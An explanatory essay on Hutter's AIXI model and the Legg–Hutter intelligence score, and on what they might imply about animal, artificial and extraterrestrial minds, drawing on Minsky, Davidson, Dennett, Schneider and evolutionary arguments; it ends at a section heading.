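# What universal agent models such as AIXI can say about non-human minds

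## The question and the AIXI model

AIXI is a mathematical definition of an agent that learns about an unknown world and acts in it as well as possible, on average, across all the worlds that a computer program could describe. The computer scientist Marcus Hutter proposed it in 2000 in *A Theory of Universal Artificial Intelligence based on Algorithmic Complexity*. The definition mentions no species, body or planet, so some researchers have taken it as a guide to minds in general, including those of animals, machines and any intelligent life that evolved elsewhere. The question is what, if anything, we can learn from it about minds we have never met.

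Extraterrestrials were part of the idea from the start. Hutter opened his paper with a scale that runs from crystals through viruses, bacteria, plants and apes to humans, "possibly continued by AI systems or ET's". He thought the most anyone could hope to find was an ordering of such systems by intelligence. If the ordering had a top element, it would be the most intelligent system possible, and AIXI is his candidate.

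### The space of possible minds

The attempt to study human and non-human minds together is older than AIXI. In 1984 the philosopher and computer scientist Aaron Sloman published "The Structure of the Space of Possible Minds", which proposed treating humans, animals and artificial minds together as "behaving systems". He wanted to drop the idea of "one major boundary between things with and without minds", a phrase from *AI expert*, a Mind Matters article on his work.

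Murray Shanahan, a professor of cognitive robotics at Imperial College London, took up Sloman's phrase "space of possible minds" in his 2016 essay *Conscious exotica*. His space contains chimpanzees, crows and octopuses. It also contains life-forms that could have evolved on other planets, or on Earth under different conditions, even if we are alone in the cosmos. To discuss artificial minds, Shanahan needed a standard of intelligence that did not presuppose a human being. He adopted the one that Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter gave in *Universal Intelligence* (2007), that intelligence measures "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". AIXI is the agent that scores highest on the mathematical version of this definition.

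The framing is still in use. In a June talk synopsis, AISB (2026), a British AI research society, proposed to map the properties of mind "without prioritizing the human", and said that such a map might help with communication with aliens, among other things. Yampolskiy (2014), in *The Universe of Minds*, went further than Sloman by treating every mind as a piece of software, and derived results from this, such as that there are infinitely many possible minds. AIXI also involves an infinite set of programs, but they represent the worlds that a mind might find itself in, while the mind itself stays the same.

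Intelligence in this sense concerns what an agent gets done. In *The Space of Possible Minds*, a 2018 piece for the website Edge, Shanahan suggested that features of consciousness that occur together in humans could occur separately in an AI, so a system might be aware of its surroundings without having emotions or the capacity to suffer. Hutter (2012), in *One Decade of Universal Artificial Intelligence*, leaves the question of whether AIXI is conscious to philosophers. The model is therefore relevant to how an unfamiliar mind might learn and choose, but it leaves open what, if anything, that mind feels.

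### Agent, environment and reward

The model starts with an agent and an environment that interact in cycles. The agent is whatever chooses actions, and the environment is everything that responds to them. In each cycle, the agent takes an action, and the environment returns an observation, such as a camera image, and a reward, a single number that indicates how good the agent's situation is. A policy is a rule that gives the agent's next action for every possible history of actions, observations and rewards.

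Legg and Hutter illustrate this with a coin game. A player guesses whether a toss of two coins will give no heads, one or two. The player wins both coins if the guess is correct and nothing otherwise. The guess is the action, the fallen coins are the observation and the winnings are the reward. With fair coins, one head comes up half the time, more often than either alternative, so a good player always guesses one. If the coins are biased, a player who keeps count will eventually notice and change the guess. The same description applies whether the player is a person, a pigeon or a program.

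Legg and Hutter took the idea of a reward channel from experiments with animals. An experimenter cannot explain a task to a rat or a dog, and so feeds the animal when it does the right thing. Legg and Hutter reasoned that an arbitrary machine might not understand instructions either. The agent's goal is fixed in the narrow sense that it always seeks more reward, but it is flexible in a broader sense because the environment can give reward for winning a game, solving a puzzle or anything else that a program can check.

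### Programs as hypotheses

If the agent knew which environment it was in, it would only need to plan. Hutter (2003) points out in *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence* that, for a known environment and a finite lifetime, one could in principle go through every possible behaviour and keep the best. The hard case is an unknown environment, where the agent needs a list of candidate environments and some way to divide its confidence among them.

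AIXI's list contains every computable environment. Each candidate is a program that takes the agent's actions as input and outputs observations and rewards. The programs range from a simple coin game to a simulation of a planet.

No amount of data can narrow such a list to one entry, because infinitely many programs agree with any finite history. Legg and Hutter illustrate this with an intelligence-test style question about how the sequence 2, 4, 6, 8 continues. The rule 2k gives 10 as the next number, while the polynomial 2k⁴ − 20k³ + 70k² − 98k + 48 gives the same first four numbers and then 58. People choose 10 because 2k is the simpler rule. They are applying Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest hypothesis that fits the data.

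To use the razor in a calculation one needs a number for simplicity. Kolmogorov complexity supplies one. The complexity of an object x is the length in bits of the shortest program that produces it:

$$K(x) := \min_p \{\ell(p) : U(p) = x\}$$

Here p is a program, ℓ(p) is its length in bits, and U is the reference machine, the universal computer on which the programs run. A string of a trillion zeros has very low complexity because a short loop prints it. A trillion random coin tosses almost always have a complexity close to a trillion bits, because no program much shorter than the string will reproduce it. The exact values depend on the reference machine.

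In 1964 Ray Solomonoff turned this kind of measure into a set of starting probabilities, the universal prior. A program of length ℓ gets the weight 2 to the power −ℓ, which is the probability of producing that program by tossing a coin for each bit. Each additional bit halves the weight, so a ten-bit program starts at 1/1024 and a twenty-bit program at about one in a million. Every computable hypothesis starts above zero, however strange it is, but one that takes a long program to state starts very low.

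The agent learns by Bayesian updating. After each observation and reward, it multiplies the weight of every hypothesis by the probability that hypothesis gave to what happened, then rescales the weights so that they add up to one. A deterministic program gives every outcome a probability of either one or zero, so one wrong prediction eliminates it, as Leike (2016) notes in *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning*. If a program involves chance, an unlikely outcome lowers its weight without eliminating it.

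### The equation

What remains is the choice of action. AIXI takes the action that leads to the highest expected total reward, where the expectation runs over all the surviving hypotheses in proportion to their weights. Hutter gives the simplest version in one line:

$$a_k := \arg\max_{a_k} \sum_{o_k r_k} \cdots \max_{a_m} \sum_{o_m r_m} \bigl(r_k + \cdots + r_m\bigr) \sum_{q\,:\,U(q,\,a_1 \ldots a_m)\,=\,o_1 r_1 \ldots o_m r_m} 2^{-\ell(q)}$$

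It is easiest to read from right to left.

- k is the current cycle and m is the last cycle of the agent's life. The letters a, o and r stand for the action, observation and reward of the cycle in their subscript.
- q is a program for an environment, ℓ(q) is its length in bits, and 2 to the power −ℓ(q) is its weight.
- The condition under the last sum, U(q, a₁…aₘ) = o₁r₁…oₘrₘ, admits only those programs which, when the reference machine U runs them on this sequence of actions, produce this sequence of observations and rewards. The sequence includes everything that has happened so far, so programs that conflict with the past drop out here. All of AIXI's learning sits in this condition.
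- rₖ + … + rₘ is the total reward from now until the end of the agent's life.
- Each remaining sum averages over what the environment might return in one cycle, and each "max" picks the best action for one cycle. They alternate because the agent acts, sees what comes back, and only then acts again, much as a chess player prepares a different reply for each move the opponent could make.
- "arg max" stands for the action that attains the highest value, as opposed to the value itself.

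The weights in the equation do not add up to one, but rescaling them would multiply the value of every action by the same factor and leave the ranking of actions unchanged. The programs q are all deterministic, but Hutter notes that a noisy environment is a mixture of deterministic ones, so the equation also covers random environments.

### Two buttons

In a small example, an agent faces two buttons and has only two hypotheses instead of AIXI's infinite list. Under hypothesis A, a 3-bit program, the left button always gives a reward of 1 and the right button gives 0. Under hypothesis B, a 5-bit program, the rewards are reversed.

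The weights are 1/8 for A and 1/32 for B. They sum to 5/32, so after rescaling A has a probability of 0.8 and B a probability of 0.2. Before its first press, the agent expects a reward of 0.8 from the left button and 0.2 from the right, so it presses left. A reward of 1 rules out hypothesis B, and the agent keeps pressing left. A reward of 0 rules out hypothesis A, which raises the probability of B to 1, and the agent switches to the right button on its next press.

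The switch is abrupt because the hypotheses are deterministic. Suppose instead that under A the left button gives a reward only nine times in ten. One failure then multiplies A's weight of 0.8 by 0.1 and B's weight of 0.2 by 1. After rescaling, A has about 0.29 and B about 0.71. The agent still switches, but it also still gives A some weight and would return to the left button if the right one failed to give rewards.

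Changing the rewards shows the role of planning. The probabilities stay at 0.8 for A and 0.2 for B, but the left button now gives a certain 0.3 under both hypotheses, while the right button gives nothing under A and 1 under B. An agent with one press remaining should take the 0.3, since the right button is worth only 0.2 on average. An agent with two presses remaining should try the right button first. It can expect 0.2 from that press, which also reveals which hypothesis is true, and 0.44 from the second (1 from the right button if B holds, otherwise 0.3 from the left). The total is 0.64, against 0.6 for pressing the left button twice. The calculation includes no separate drive for curiosity. Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026) explain in *From AGI to ASI* that AIXI explores when it expects the information to bring more reward later, and stops once it is sufficiently certain.

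### The Legg–Hutter score

The same ingredients give a scale on which one can, in principle, place any agent. Legg and Hutter define the universal intelligence of a policy π, which many writers now call its Legg–Hutter score, as

$$\Upsilon(\pi) := \sum_{\mu \in E} 2^{-K(\mu)}\, V_\mu^\pi$$

Υ (upsilon) is the score. E is the set of all computable environments in which the total reward can never exceed 1, and μ is one of them. V is the total reward that an agent with policy π can expect in μ, and K(μ) is the Kolmogorov complexity of μ. The score is the agent's expected reward summed over all these environments, with simpler ones (those with lower K(μ)) weighted more heavily.

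Legg and Hutter check the formula against a few simple agents. An agent that acts at random does badly in almost every environment and gets a low score. Deep Blue, the IBM chess computer that beat Garry Kasparov, also scores low, because it excels in one fairly complex environment, which carries little weight, and fails in nearly all the rest. A simple program that keeps a table of which action has brought reward after which observation would score higher than Deep Blue, because it can exploit simple regularities in any environment that has them. An agent that remembers more of its history, or looks further ahead, does better still.

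No agent scores 0 or 1 because, as Leike explains, the set of environments includes a "heaven" that gives full reward whatever the agent does and a "hell" that never gives any.

### What AIXI is best at

AIXI has the highest possible Legg–Hutter score, as Leike's thesis proves in a few lines. Because expected value is linear, the weighted sum of a policy's values across all environments equals its value in a single mixture of them, where each environment occurs with its prior weight. AIXI is defined as the policy with the highest value in that mixture. Leike notes that the result is unsurprising, because Legg and Hutter built the score from the same quantity that AIXI maximises.

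The theorem is that no agent has a higher expected reward than AIXI, averaged over all computable environments under the universal prior. This is weaker than the claim that AIXI is the best agent in each environment. Ten presses in the first two-button world, with the original payoffs, are enough to show the difference.

| Policy | Reward if A holds | Reward if B holds | Average with weights 0.8 and 0.2 |
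|---|---|---|---|
| Start left, switch after a failure | 10 | 9 | 9.8 |
| Always press left | 10 | 0 | 8 |
| Always press right | 0 | 10 | 2 |

AIXI's recipe produces the first policy, which has the best average. But if B is true, a creature that can only press the right button beats it.

In this toy case the loss is a single point, and the better learner never falls behind again. AIXI, however, does not always catch up in the long run. Leike presents a theorem by Laurent Orseau that shows why. In one environment, one action gives half a point every time, while the other leads into a barren stretch so long that it uses up nearly all the future value the agent cares about. Exploration sacrifices so much value that an agent of AIXI's type eventually stops exploring for good. A second environment looks the same up to that moment, but then the barren path starts to lead to a full point in every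 cycle. The agent never discovers this, so it remains forever half a point below the best attainable value, on a scale where the maximum is one. Orseau calls this the good enough effect.

Earlier statements of AIXI's merits can sound stronger than this. Legg and Hutter report a proof that AIXI converges to optimal performance wherever a general agent can. Leike writes that this theorem has caused much confusion. It guarantees success on histories that include enough exploration of the environment, but AIXI may not explore that much on its own. Hutter also cites Pareto optimality, which means that no other agent does at least as well in every environment and better in at least one. Leike proved that every policy has this property in the class of all computable environments, including policies that never do anything useful.

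Genewein and colleagues state that when an agent only has to forecast a sequence and its actions do not affect what comes next, Solomonoff's method has the lowest cumulative error of any predictor, on average over all computable environments. Guarantees are harder to give for action, because a wrong choice can cut the agent off from the evidence it needed to correct the mistake.

### What the model assumes

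Hutter's 2003 introduction describes AIXI as having no adjustable parameters and making no assumption about the environment except that it is computable. That is a fair description of what AIXI assumes about the environment, but the model also rests on other assumptions.

1. The world is computable: a program could work out the probability of every next observation and reward. This leaves room for chance, since one can compute the odds of a coin toss without being able to predict it. Leike notes that quantum mechanics and general relativity in their current forms are computable, so the assumption may well hold for our universe, though Genewein and colleagues mention Roger Penrose as a dissenter.
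2. Simpler hypotheses deserve more initial belief, where simplicity means a short program on some chosen reference machine.
3. A single number, the reward, expresses everything the agent aims at. It arrives from outside and stays within fixed bounds. Without bounds, as Leike observes, it can become unclear what the best action even is.
4. There is a rule for weighing early rewards against late ones, either a fixed lifetime or a discounting scheme that shrinks rewards the further off they are.
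5. The agent has unlimited computation. AIXI is incomputable, so real machines can only approximate it.
6. A clean boundary separates the agent from the world. Hutter pictures them as two machines that pass symbols to each other on shared tapes, while each also has a private working tape that the other cannot reach. Nothing in the environment can damage or rewrite the agent, and AIXI does not appear among the worlds it considers.

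The fourth item can change which of two agents counts as more successful. Legg and Hutter compare an agent that quickly finds a way to earn 0.9 per cycle with one that explores for 80 cycles, earning 0.2 in each, and then earns 1.0 per cycle. At 100 cycles the first has about 90 points and the second has 36. At 1,000 cycles the second leads by 936 to about 900. With a discount of 5 per cent per cycle, an agent looks only about 20 cycles ahead and would give little weight to the later lead. Legg and Hutter's score avoids choosing a discount by capping the total reward an environment can give, which moves the time preference from the agent into the environment.

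Only the first assumption is purely about the world. The others concern the agent or its situation, so a mind could evolve in our universe and satisfy none of them.

### Three claims about other minds

People who apply AIXI to unfamiliar minds may have any of three claims in view, and each needs different evidence.

The descriptive claim is that other minds work like AIXI, in that they hold many hypotheses about the world, trust the simple ones more, and plan for the highest expected total of something like reward. This is the boldest of the three claims, and Hutter does not make it in general. In 2000 he wrote that most, if not all, known facets of intelligence amount to maximising some utility function, a single numerical ranking of outcomes, and he named survival and spread as the goal of animals and humans. But in his later overview he expects models of human intelligence to be messy,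 and says that his theory helps us understand it "to a limited extent". He also points out that AIXI would be an odd creature, because it begins with essentially no knowledge of our world and would have to learn vision, movement and language from scratch. A robot with AIXI for a brain would need a teacher at first, or it would run out of battery.

The limit claim is that more capable minds perform more like AIXI, whatever goes on inside them. Genewein and colleagues, whose group at Google DeepMind includes both Legg and Hutter, defend a version of it for machines. They treat AIXI as the endpoint of a continuum of intelligence, which increasingly powerful systems can approach from below. But they write that a specialised algorithm may do better than AIXI on a particular set of tasks, and that AIXI's advantage becomes certain only as the set of tasks grows broader. This matters for evolved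 minds, because an animal whose ancestors have lived in one niche for millions of years looks more like the specialised algorithm. So the limit claim seems much more plausible for minds that have to cope with a very wide range of problems than for minds that excel at a few.

The limit claim can also be true where the descriptive claim is false. Leike proved that computable policies come arbitrarily close to the maximum Legg–Hutter score. His argument is simple: store AIXI's choices for a large enough number of initial cycles in a table, and do anything after that. An agent following this table would act nearly as well as AIXI without forming hypotheses or making plans. Nobody expects to find such an agent, since the table would be enormous and somebody would have to fill it in. But the proof shows that a high score alone is weak evidence about how a mind works.

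The measurement claim is the most modest. AIXI marks an upper bound and the Legg–Hutter score gives a scale beneath it, neither of which requires a mind to resemble AIXI. Genewein and colleagues suggest a comparison with thermodynamics, a well-understood theory that is not enough on its own to design a modern engine. Legg and Hutter call their measure "in no way anthropocentric" because it rests on computation rather than on the abilities that human culture values. The measure is hard to apply, however. When they tried to place a human being on the scale, they could say only that people should do well in very simple environments. Much of the human brain is specialised for the human senses, and they thought it possible that the human score is not that high compared with some machine learning algorithms, but wrote that this is difficult to know without experiments.

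## Why unknown minds might resemble an ideal agent

Nobody has observed an extraterrestrial mind, so the case for expecting one to resemble AIXI rests on general arguments. These start from the limits that every problem-solver faces, the definition of intelligence, what it takes to recognise a mind, and the likely age of other civilisations. Some of these arguments are older than AIXI, so their conclusions may not match it closely.

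### Shared limits and shared ideas

Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI research, argued in *Communication with Alien Intelligence* (1985) that we would be able to talk to aliens because they would think much as we do. He gave two reasons, which he called economics and sparseness, but admitted at the start that his arguments were very weak.

The economics argument starts from the premise that every problem-solver has limited space, time and materials. To use these well, it needs ways to represent its situation and work on those representations. The idea of a thing helps it manage space and materials, and the idea of a goal helps it manage time. Minsky held that aliens will have these ideas too, because they are easy to evolve and have no easily evolved alternatives.

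Minsky illustrates this with memory. A scene with 50 features has about a quadrillion (2⁵⁰) possible subsets. A creature that remembered only whole scenes would hardly ever meet the same one twice, so it could not learn from experience. Grouping features into objects helps because the creature can then recognise an old object in a new place. For similar reasons, he expected intelligent aliens to break problems into subgoals, look for causes, and plan before filling in details.

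The sparseness argument is about where ideas come from:

1. Minds and evolution find new ideas by searching, and they tend to try simple processes before complicated ones.
2. Very few simple processes do anything useful, and those few nearly all do the same thing.
3. Therefore, searches on different planets will come across the same early ideas.

Minsky's evidence that useful simple processes are few and alike came from a survey he made with his student Daniel Bobrow. They looked at Turing machines, minimal computers that read and write symbols on a tape according to a finite set of rules. Minsky listed the possible sets of rules and examined how the first few thousand machines behaved. Some stopped, many erased their input, and most got stuck repeating the same steps. The few that did anything interesting all made a string of symbols longer by one, again and again. Minsky called these counting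 devices A-machines and took them to be the beginnings of arithmetic. He expected a different way of counting to appear only much later in the list, in a machine so complicated that any brain would probably find many A-machines first.

He also pointed out how hard it is to change arithmetic slightly. Suppose someone drops the number 4 and decides that 2 plus 2 is 5. Then 5 has to be even, and so do 7 and 9, so the person has only renamed the numbers. If someone instead treats 139 and 145 as the same number, then 6 is zero and 4 plus 5 is 3, which makes the arithmetic useless for keeping track of real things. So two minds that each find something like arithmetic have probably found exactly the same thing.

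The survey is sound within its limits, but counting was almost bound to appear in it. A Turing machine that stays on a limited stretch of tape can only be in finitely many situations, so it must eventually stop or repeat itself. A machine that does neither must keep moving onto fresh tape, and the simplest way to leave a result there is to add one mark at a time. This should hold for any search through step-by-step programs. The survey gives no evidence about objects, causes or goals, which Minsky only suspected would behave like arithmetic. In an interview with Sean Carroll, the physicist Daniel Whiteson suggested that the exercise also takes discrete bodies and our foundations of mathematics for granted, and that beings whose bodies flow into one another might not start from counting.

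The philosopher Nicholas Rescher came to nearly the opposite conclusion in *Extraterrestrial Science*, an essay in the same volume as Minsky's. He argues that science results from an interaction between nature and those who inquire into it. Nature may be the same everywhere, but inquirers differ in body, senses and society, so their science will differ too. He compares the science of remote aliens to the human science of the remote future, and thinks we could not understand either from our present position. He also denies that intelligent beings must develop science at all. Whiteson (2026) similarly suggests in *Do aliens do physics?* that aliens might understand time and causality differently, or build technology without a theory of how it works.

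Minsky had already conceded part of this, writing that his arguments might cover only the fairly early stages of mental evolution, when beings still care about survival, communication and control of the physical world. Beyond that point, he thought we could hope to share little more with them than their methods of accounting for the space and time they use. He also accepted that sparseness must fail somewhere, because complicated things have many variations and alternatives. Developed science is complicated, so aliens could share our arithmetic but have a physics that we cannot follow.

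AIXI is compatible with Rescher's view too. Two AIXI agents with the same prior but different senses would receive different data and could settle on very different programs to predict that data, so they might have little in common besides their method.

Minsky's economics argument gives little support to AIXI as a model of unknown minds. He argues that minds need objects and subgoals because resources are scarce, but AIXI has unlimited computation and can compare programs for entire worlds without dividing those worlds into things. If he is right, bounded agents will resemble each other in ways that AIXI does not share. His sparseness argument comes closer to supporting it, because a search that tries short programs first favours simple hypotheses, much as the universal prior does. Biologists have since measured a bias towards simple forms in evolution.

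### Intelligence as a continuum

Hutter, Legg and their colleagues argue from the top of the scale downwards. In the form that Genewein and colleagues give it, the argument is roughly this:

1. The Legg–Hutter score measures general intelligence.
2. Agents lie on a continuum by this measure, and AIXI is at the end of it.
3. A mind that becomes more generally capable moves along the continuum.
4. Therefore, the more capable a mind is, the more closely its performance approaches AIXI's.

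The argument does not depend on how a mind arose, so it would apply on any planet. But a critic could call it circular. AIXI gets the highest score because the score weights environments by AIXI's own prior, so someone who doubts the prior has no independent reason to accept the score.

The two-button world makes it possible to see how much this matters. Hypothesis A (the left button pays) started at 0.8 and B (the right button pays) at 0.2, because A had the shorter program. A different reference machine could reverse the two lengths or make the gap wider. These are the average rewards over ten presses:

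| Policy | A has 0.8 | B has 0.8 | B has 0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start left, switch after a failure | 9.8 | 9.2 | 9.05 |
| Start right, switch after a failure | 9.2 | 9.8 | 9.95 |
| Always press left | 8 | 2 | 0.5 |
| Always press right | 2 | 8 | 9.5 |

Which agent scores highest depends on the weights. With moderate weights, both agents that learn do better than both that never learn. This advantage shrinks as the weights become lopsided, and once B has more than 10/11 of the probability, an agent that can only press right does better than the learner that starts on the left.

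Genewein and colleagues answer that the universal prior is mathematically motivated, not arbitrary. Any universal machine can also imitate any other using an interpreter of fixed length, so switching machines changes program lengths by a bounded amount. They grant that the choice may still matter in practice. A 100-bit interpreter, for example, can change a hypothesis's weight by a factor of 2¹⁰⁰, or about 10³⁰. A learner can overcome such a bad start with enough data, but a mortal creature may not live long enough to collect it.

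The circularity limits what the argument can show, but does not make it worthless. The argument applies only to minds that face a wide enough range of problems, and whether they do depends on their circumstances, not on a definition. Genewein and colleagues consider restricting the score to tasks of human interest, but say that a strict restriction would invalidate many of AIXI's guarantees. Aliens would presumably have their own list of interesting tasks, so humans and aliens could each become more capable by their own standards without becoming much more alike.

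Another objection is that agents with equal scores can have different inner workings. Leike's enormous table of stored actions is an extreme example. A high score does not even guarantee good behaviour in a particular world. An environment whose shortest program is 40 bits long has a weight of about one in a trillion, so an agent could fail in it completely and lose no more than a trillionth of a point. Our own world may well take more than 40 bits to describe, so an agent could score very near the top of the scale and still be helpless here.

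A system that can learn to do well in most worlds would have little reason to fail in ours. Some theorems also link broad competence to having an internal model of the world. Even so, capable minds could organise what they know very differently. Genewein and colleagues discuss the computer scientist Neil Lawrence's argument that humans must form deep models and coarse abstractions because they can think much faster than they can take in or pass on information. A machine that exchanges data at high speed, or an alien species that could share memories directly, may not need such models and abstractions, or may form different ones.

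### Could we recognise a mind that was not rational?

To know what a stranger's words mean, we need to know what they believe, but to find out what they believe, we usually have to understand their words. In "On the Very Idea of a Conceptual Scheme" (1974), the philosopher Donald Davidson argued that we can understand them only by assuming that most of their beliefs are true and consistent by our own standards. Philosophers call this the principle of charity.

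In his example, a friend with good eyesight and a clear view sees a ketch sail past and calls it a yawl, a kind of sailing boat whose rear mast is in a different position. The friend is more likely to be using the word "yawl" differently than to be wrong about where the mast is. If we could make sense of a creature's behaviour only by supposing that it was wrong about nearly everything, we would have no good grounds for saying it had beliefs at all.

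Daniel Dennett extended the idea from speakers to anything that acts. In "True Believers" (1981), he described the intentional stance, in which we treat a thing as rational, work out what it ought to believe and want given its situation, and predict that it will do whatever serves those wants. For Dennett, anything whose behaviour this strategy predicts reliably and in detail is a believer in the full sense. He imagined Martians who could predict every movement of a stockbroker's fingers as he phones in an order for shares. They would still miss something if they did not see that countless other movements and sounds would have placed the same order.

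If only roughly rational things can have beliefs and goals, and every mind has them, then every mind is roughly rational. Any mind would to that extent resemble an ideal agent, however it evolved.

But this may be a limit on us rather than on minds. The novelist Stanisław Lem wrote several books in which humans fail to understand an alien intelligence, and Simons discusses their implications in *A Philosophy of First Contact*. Lem called our confidence in such encounters the myth of cognitive universality. In *Solaris*, scientists study an apparently living ocean that never reacts in the same way twice, and generations of research yield no firm conclusion. In *Fiasco*, a human envoy lands on an inhabited planet, sees only structures like termite hills, and realises too late that they are the inhabitants. Simons thinks we might lack the questions and instruments to recognise such beings, although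 he treats permanent failure as only one of the lessons a reader could take from Lem.

Davidson and Dennett reply that having beliefs is nothing more than being open to this kind of interpretation. On that view, it makes no sense to speak of a mind that nobody could interpret. Minsky made a similar argument when an imagined critic asked whether stones and storms might be intelligent in other ways. He answered that there is no point in using the same word if one cannot say how their intelligence is similar.

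The reply seems defensible as an account of what "mind" means, but it makes the conclusion true partly by definition. A system that we could not interpret might still build things, spread between stars or arrive at Earth, and refusing to call it a mind would not help us predict what it will do. It also doesn't follow that humans could interpret every mind, since Lem's ocean might make perfect sense to another ocean but not to us.

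Rough rationality is also a much weaker standard than AIXI's. Neither Davidson nor Dennett requires a universal prior or the highest possible expected reward. Charity also rules out very little without independent evidence of what a creature wants. The creature that always presses the right-hand button may want rewards and believe hypothesis B, or it may simply want to press that button, and it is rational on either account. Davidson and Dennett's argument therefore supports only a weak version of the descriptive claim.

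### Old civilisations may be artificial

The philosopher Susan Schneider argues that the minds we are most likely to meet did not evolve directly. In her Nautilus article *It May Not Feel Like Anything To Be an Alien* (2020), she points out that Earth is fairly young and that the oldest civilisations could be billions of years older than ours. According to Lane's *Self-Preservation and Information*, the median age of the galaxy's potentially habitable planets is about two billion years greater than Earth's. Schneider thinks a technological species may need only a few hundred years to move from biological to artificial intelligence. KET's *Alien Minds* traces this "short window observation" to the NASA historian Steven Dick. If the window lasts 300 years and a technological civilisation survives for a million years, it is biological for 0.03 per cent of that time.

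Schneider concludes that the greatest alien intelligences are probably postbiological, meaning that they grew out of civilisations that were once biological. Applying AIXI to them requires the further assumption that artificial minds come closer to the ideal than evolved ones. Schneider gives some reasons to expect artificial minds to be more capable. Neurons peak at about 200 hertz, while transistors run at billions of hertz. The skull and the body's energy supply limit the size of a brain, but an artificial mind could in principle spread across a planet or further.

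Another argument is based on how engineers now build AI. Genewein and colleagues note that training a very large model to predict varied data can count as a limited approximation of the universal predictor inside AIXI. Adding explicit planning would bring such a model closer to the rest of AIXI. They describe these arguments as incomplete and inconclusive, and alien engineers may have built AI differently.

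More computing power may also add less intelligence than expected. Genewein and colleagues say that brute-force approximations of AIXI need very rapidly growing resources for steady gains in intelligence. If each equal step took ten times as much computation as the last, a millionfold increase would produce six steps. A billion years' head start would help mainly if it led to better algorithms, and even those would be limited by the speed of light and the energy that computation requires.

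Schneider herself doubts that we could predict what such beings are like. An AI that keeps improving itself could quickly take a form we would not recognise. Some might choose to keep features of the species that built them, but that would restrict their design. Both possibilities are consistent with the limit claim, since a mind could become stranger internally while its performance improved. But her argument and the limit claim together do not justify expecting a familiar kind of reasoner.

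The evidence for a transition to artificial minds comes from one unfinished case, our own. People have generalised from their own technology before. Djorgovski (2025), in *Imagining the Alien*, recalls that when radio was new, Nikola Tesla, Thomas Edison and Guglielmo Marconi all believed that they had picked up signals from Mars. Marconi thought that the Martians were sending the letter M in Morse code. The inventors were working at frequencies that cannot pass through Earth's upper atmosphere. Expecting aliens to be artificial could be the same mistake. Schneider has more to go on than Marconi did, however, because the advantages she lists are physical. Djorgovski himself regards AI as effectively an alien intelligence that may teach us something about other alien minds.

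### Counting possible minds

All of these arguments generalise about minds that nobody has seen, and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky thinks we should resist doing this. In *The Design Space of Minds-in-General*, an essay on the website Read the Sequences, he considers every mind that could be specified in a trillion bits or less. There are about two to the power of a trillion such specifications, and each is a chance for a claim about all minds to be false or for a claim about at least one mind to be true. Yudkowsky writes that humans occupy a tiny part of this space because they share a brain architecture, whereas two AI designs might be less similar to each other than a person is to a petunia.

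However, a generalisation with many chances to be false isn't necessarily likely to be false, and some generalisations hold however many cases are counted. For example, no program of any length can correctly determine, for every program, whether that program will eventually stop. The theorem that no agent beats AIXI's average likewise applies to all of Yudkowsky's minds, so the counting argument doesn't weaken this upper bound.

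The counting argument refutes the descriptive claim if that claim covers all possible minds, because a single table of stored actions would be a counterexample. Most people who make such claims mean only the minds that evolution or engineering would actually produce. The counting argument is much weaker against this narrower claim, because most strings of a trillion bits would be noise, and neither evolution nor engineers pick strings at random. One could give simpler minds more weight, but that would assume a preference for simplicity, which is part of what is in dispute.

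Yudkowsky also suggests that AIXI may be one of the powerful processes that we would not recognise as minds, since it could not recognise itself in a mirror. If so, the ideal agent is very different from the minds whose behaviour it is supposed to help explain.

### What evolution on Earth suggests

The history of life is the obvious place to look for evidence of which minds actually arise. Many people who search for alien signals assume that life tends to get smarter once it has started. *Paleontological Tests* (Lineweaver, 2007) calls this the Planet of the Apes Hypothesis, after the film in which apes take over when human civilisation collapses. If the hypothesis were true, we could expect minds elsewhere to become more intelligent on their own. Frank Drake, who ran the first radio search for extraterrestrials in 1960, told Lineweaver that the fossil record shows brains growing steadily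 in all varieties of animals.

The main evidence for this trend is the encephalisation quotient, which compares an animal's brain size with the size expected for its body. Lineweaver objects that people chose this trait because humans have so much of it. To illustrate, he graphs nose length relative to body size in the same way. Noses get longer among the ancestors of elephants, and someone who looked only at that lineage might conclude that evolution favours long noses. Most of the lineages on the brain graph stayed at about the same level after they split from ours.

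Birds, dolphins and hoofed and carnivorous mammals are exceptions, since their brains grew after the split. Lineweaver replies that they were not fully independent of us. The last common ancestor of dolphins and humans, which lived about 85 million years ago, already had a head, a small brain and a long-established set of genes for modifying it. Eyes are a similar case. The animals that evolved them separately had shared roughly 3,500 million years of ancestry and then been apart for about 500 million. They had therefore been independent for only about 12 per cent of their history, whereas extraterrestrials would share no ancestry with us.

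He adds that big brains have not led other animals to develop technology. Dolphins have had large brains for about 20 million years without building a radio telescope, and octopuses show no sign of doing so. *A Lonely Universe*, an article in Inference, restates the general point that more recent transitions on the tree of life tend to be more specific and less common.

Mussini (2023), in *Children of time*, interprets the evolutionary record differently. At least some of the abilities on which human civilisation depends, including general intelligence, social life, tool use and culture, have evolved repeatedly and often together, in primates, whales, elephants, crows, parrots and cephalopods. He counts at least three separate origins of high general intelligence among Old World monkeys and apes alone. In some relatives of dolphins, brains grew faster over the last 10 million years than they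 did in our own ancestors. All of this happened within about the last 102 million years, and Mussini attributes the timing to the growing diversity of life, which produced an ever wider range of minds. Only humans have built up technology through culture that accumulates over generations, and he concludes that we are probably the first species on Earth to do this but unlikely to be the last.

Mussini's evidence makes it harder to treat high intelligence as peculiar to one lineage. It does less to answer Lineweaver's point about ancestry, because all of Mussini's examples are animals and his conclusion is about planets where something like animals already exists. The biologist Simon Conway Morris has changed his emphasis on this question. He argued in a 2003 book that creatures functionally similar to humans are inevitable on other planets, but Smithsonian Magazine reports that he stressed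 in a later talk how far other animals fall short of human reasoning.

Lineweaver defines human-like intelligence as the ability to build and operate a radio telescope. An octopus could fail that test and still learn and choose very well by the standards of the Legg–Hutter score. His argument therefore bears mainly on how often highly capable minds arise, and much less on how they would perform. It also affects how much we can infer from animals. If a chimpanzee and a human learn in the same way, they most likely inherited it from a common ancestor. A similarity between a human and an octopus would be better evidence of something general, because their lineages separated about 600 million years ago, though both are still animals with a shared ancestor.

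## The simplicity prior: would other minds share it?

Before it has any evidence, AIXI gives more weight to hypotheses with short programs. If other minds start with a similar preference, an alien scientist and a human scientist with the same data might soon agree about it. But the length of a program depends on the reference machine, and two species could have very different equivalents of one, or none. How much this matters depends on whether a mind only has to predict the world or also has to act in it.

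### The invariance theorem

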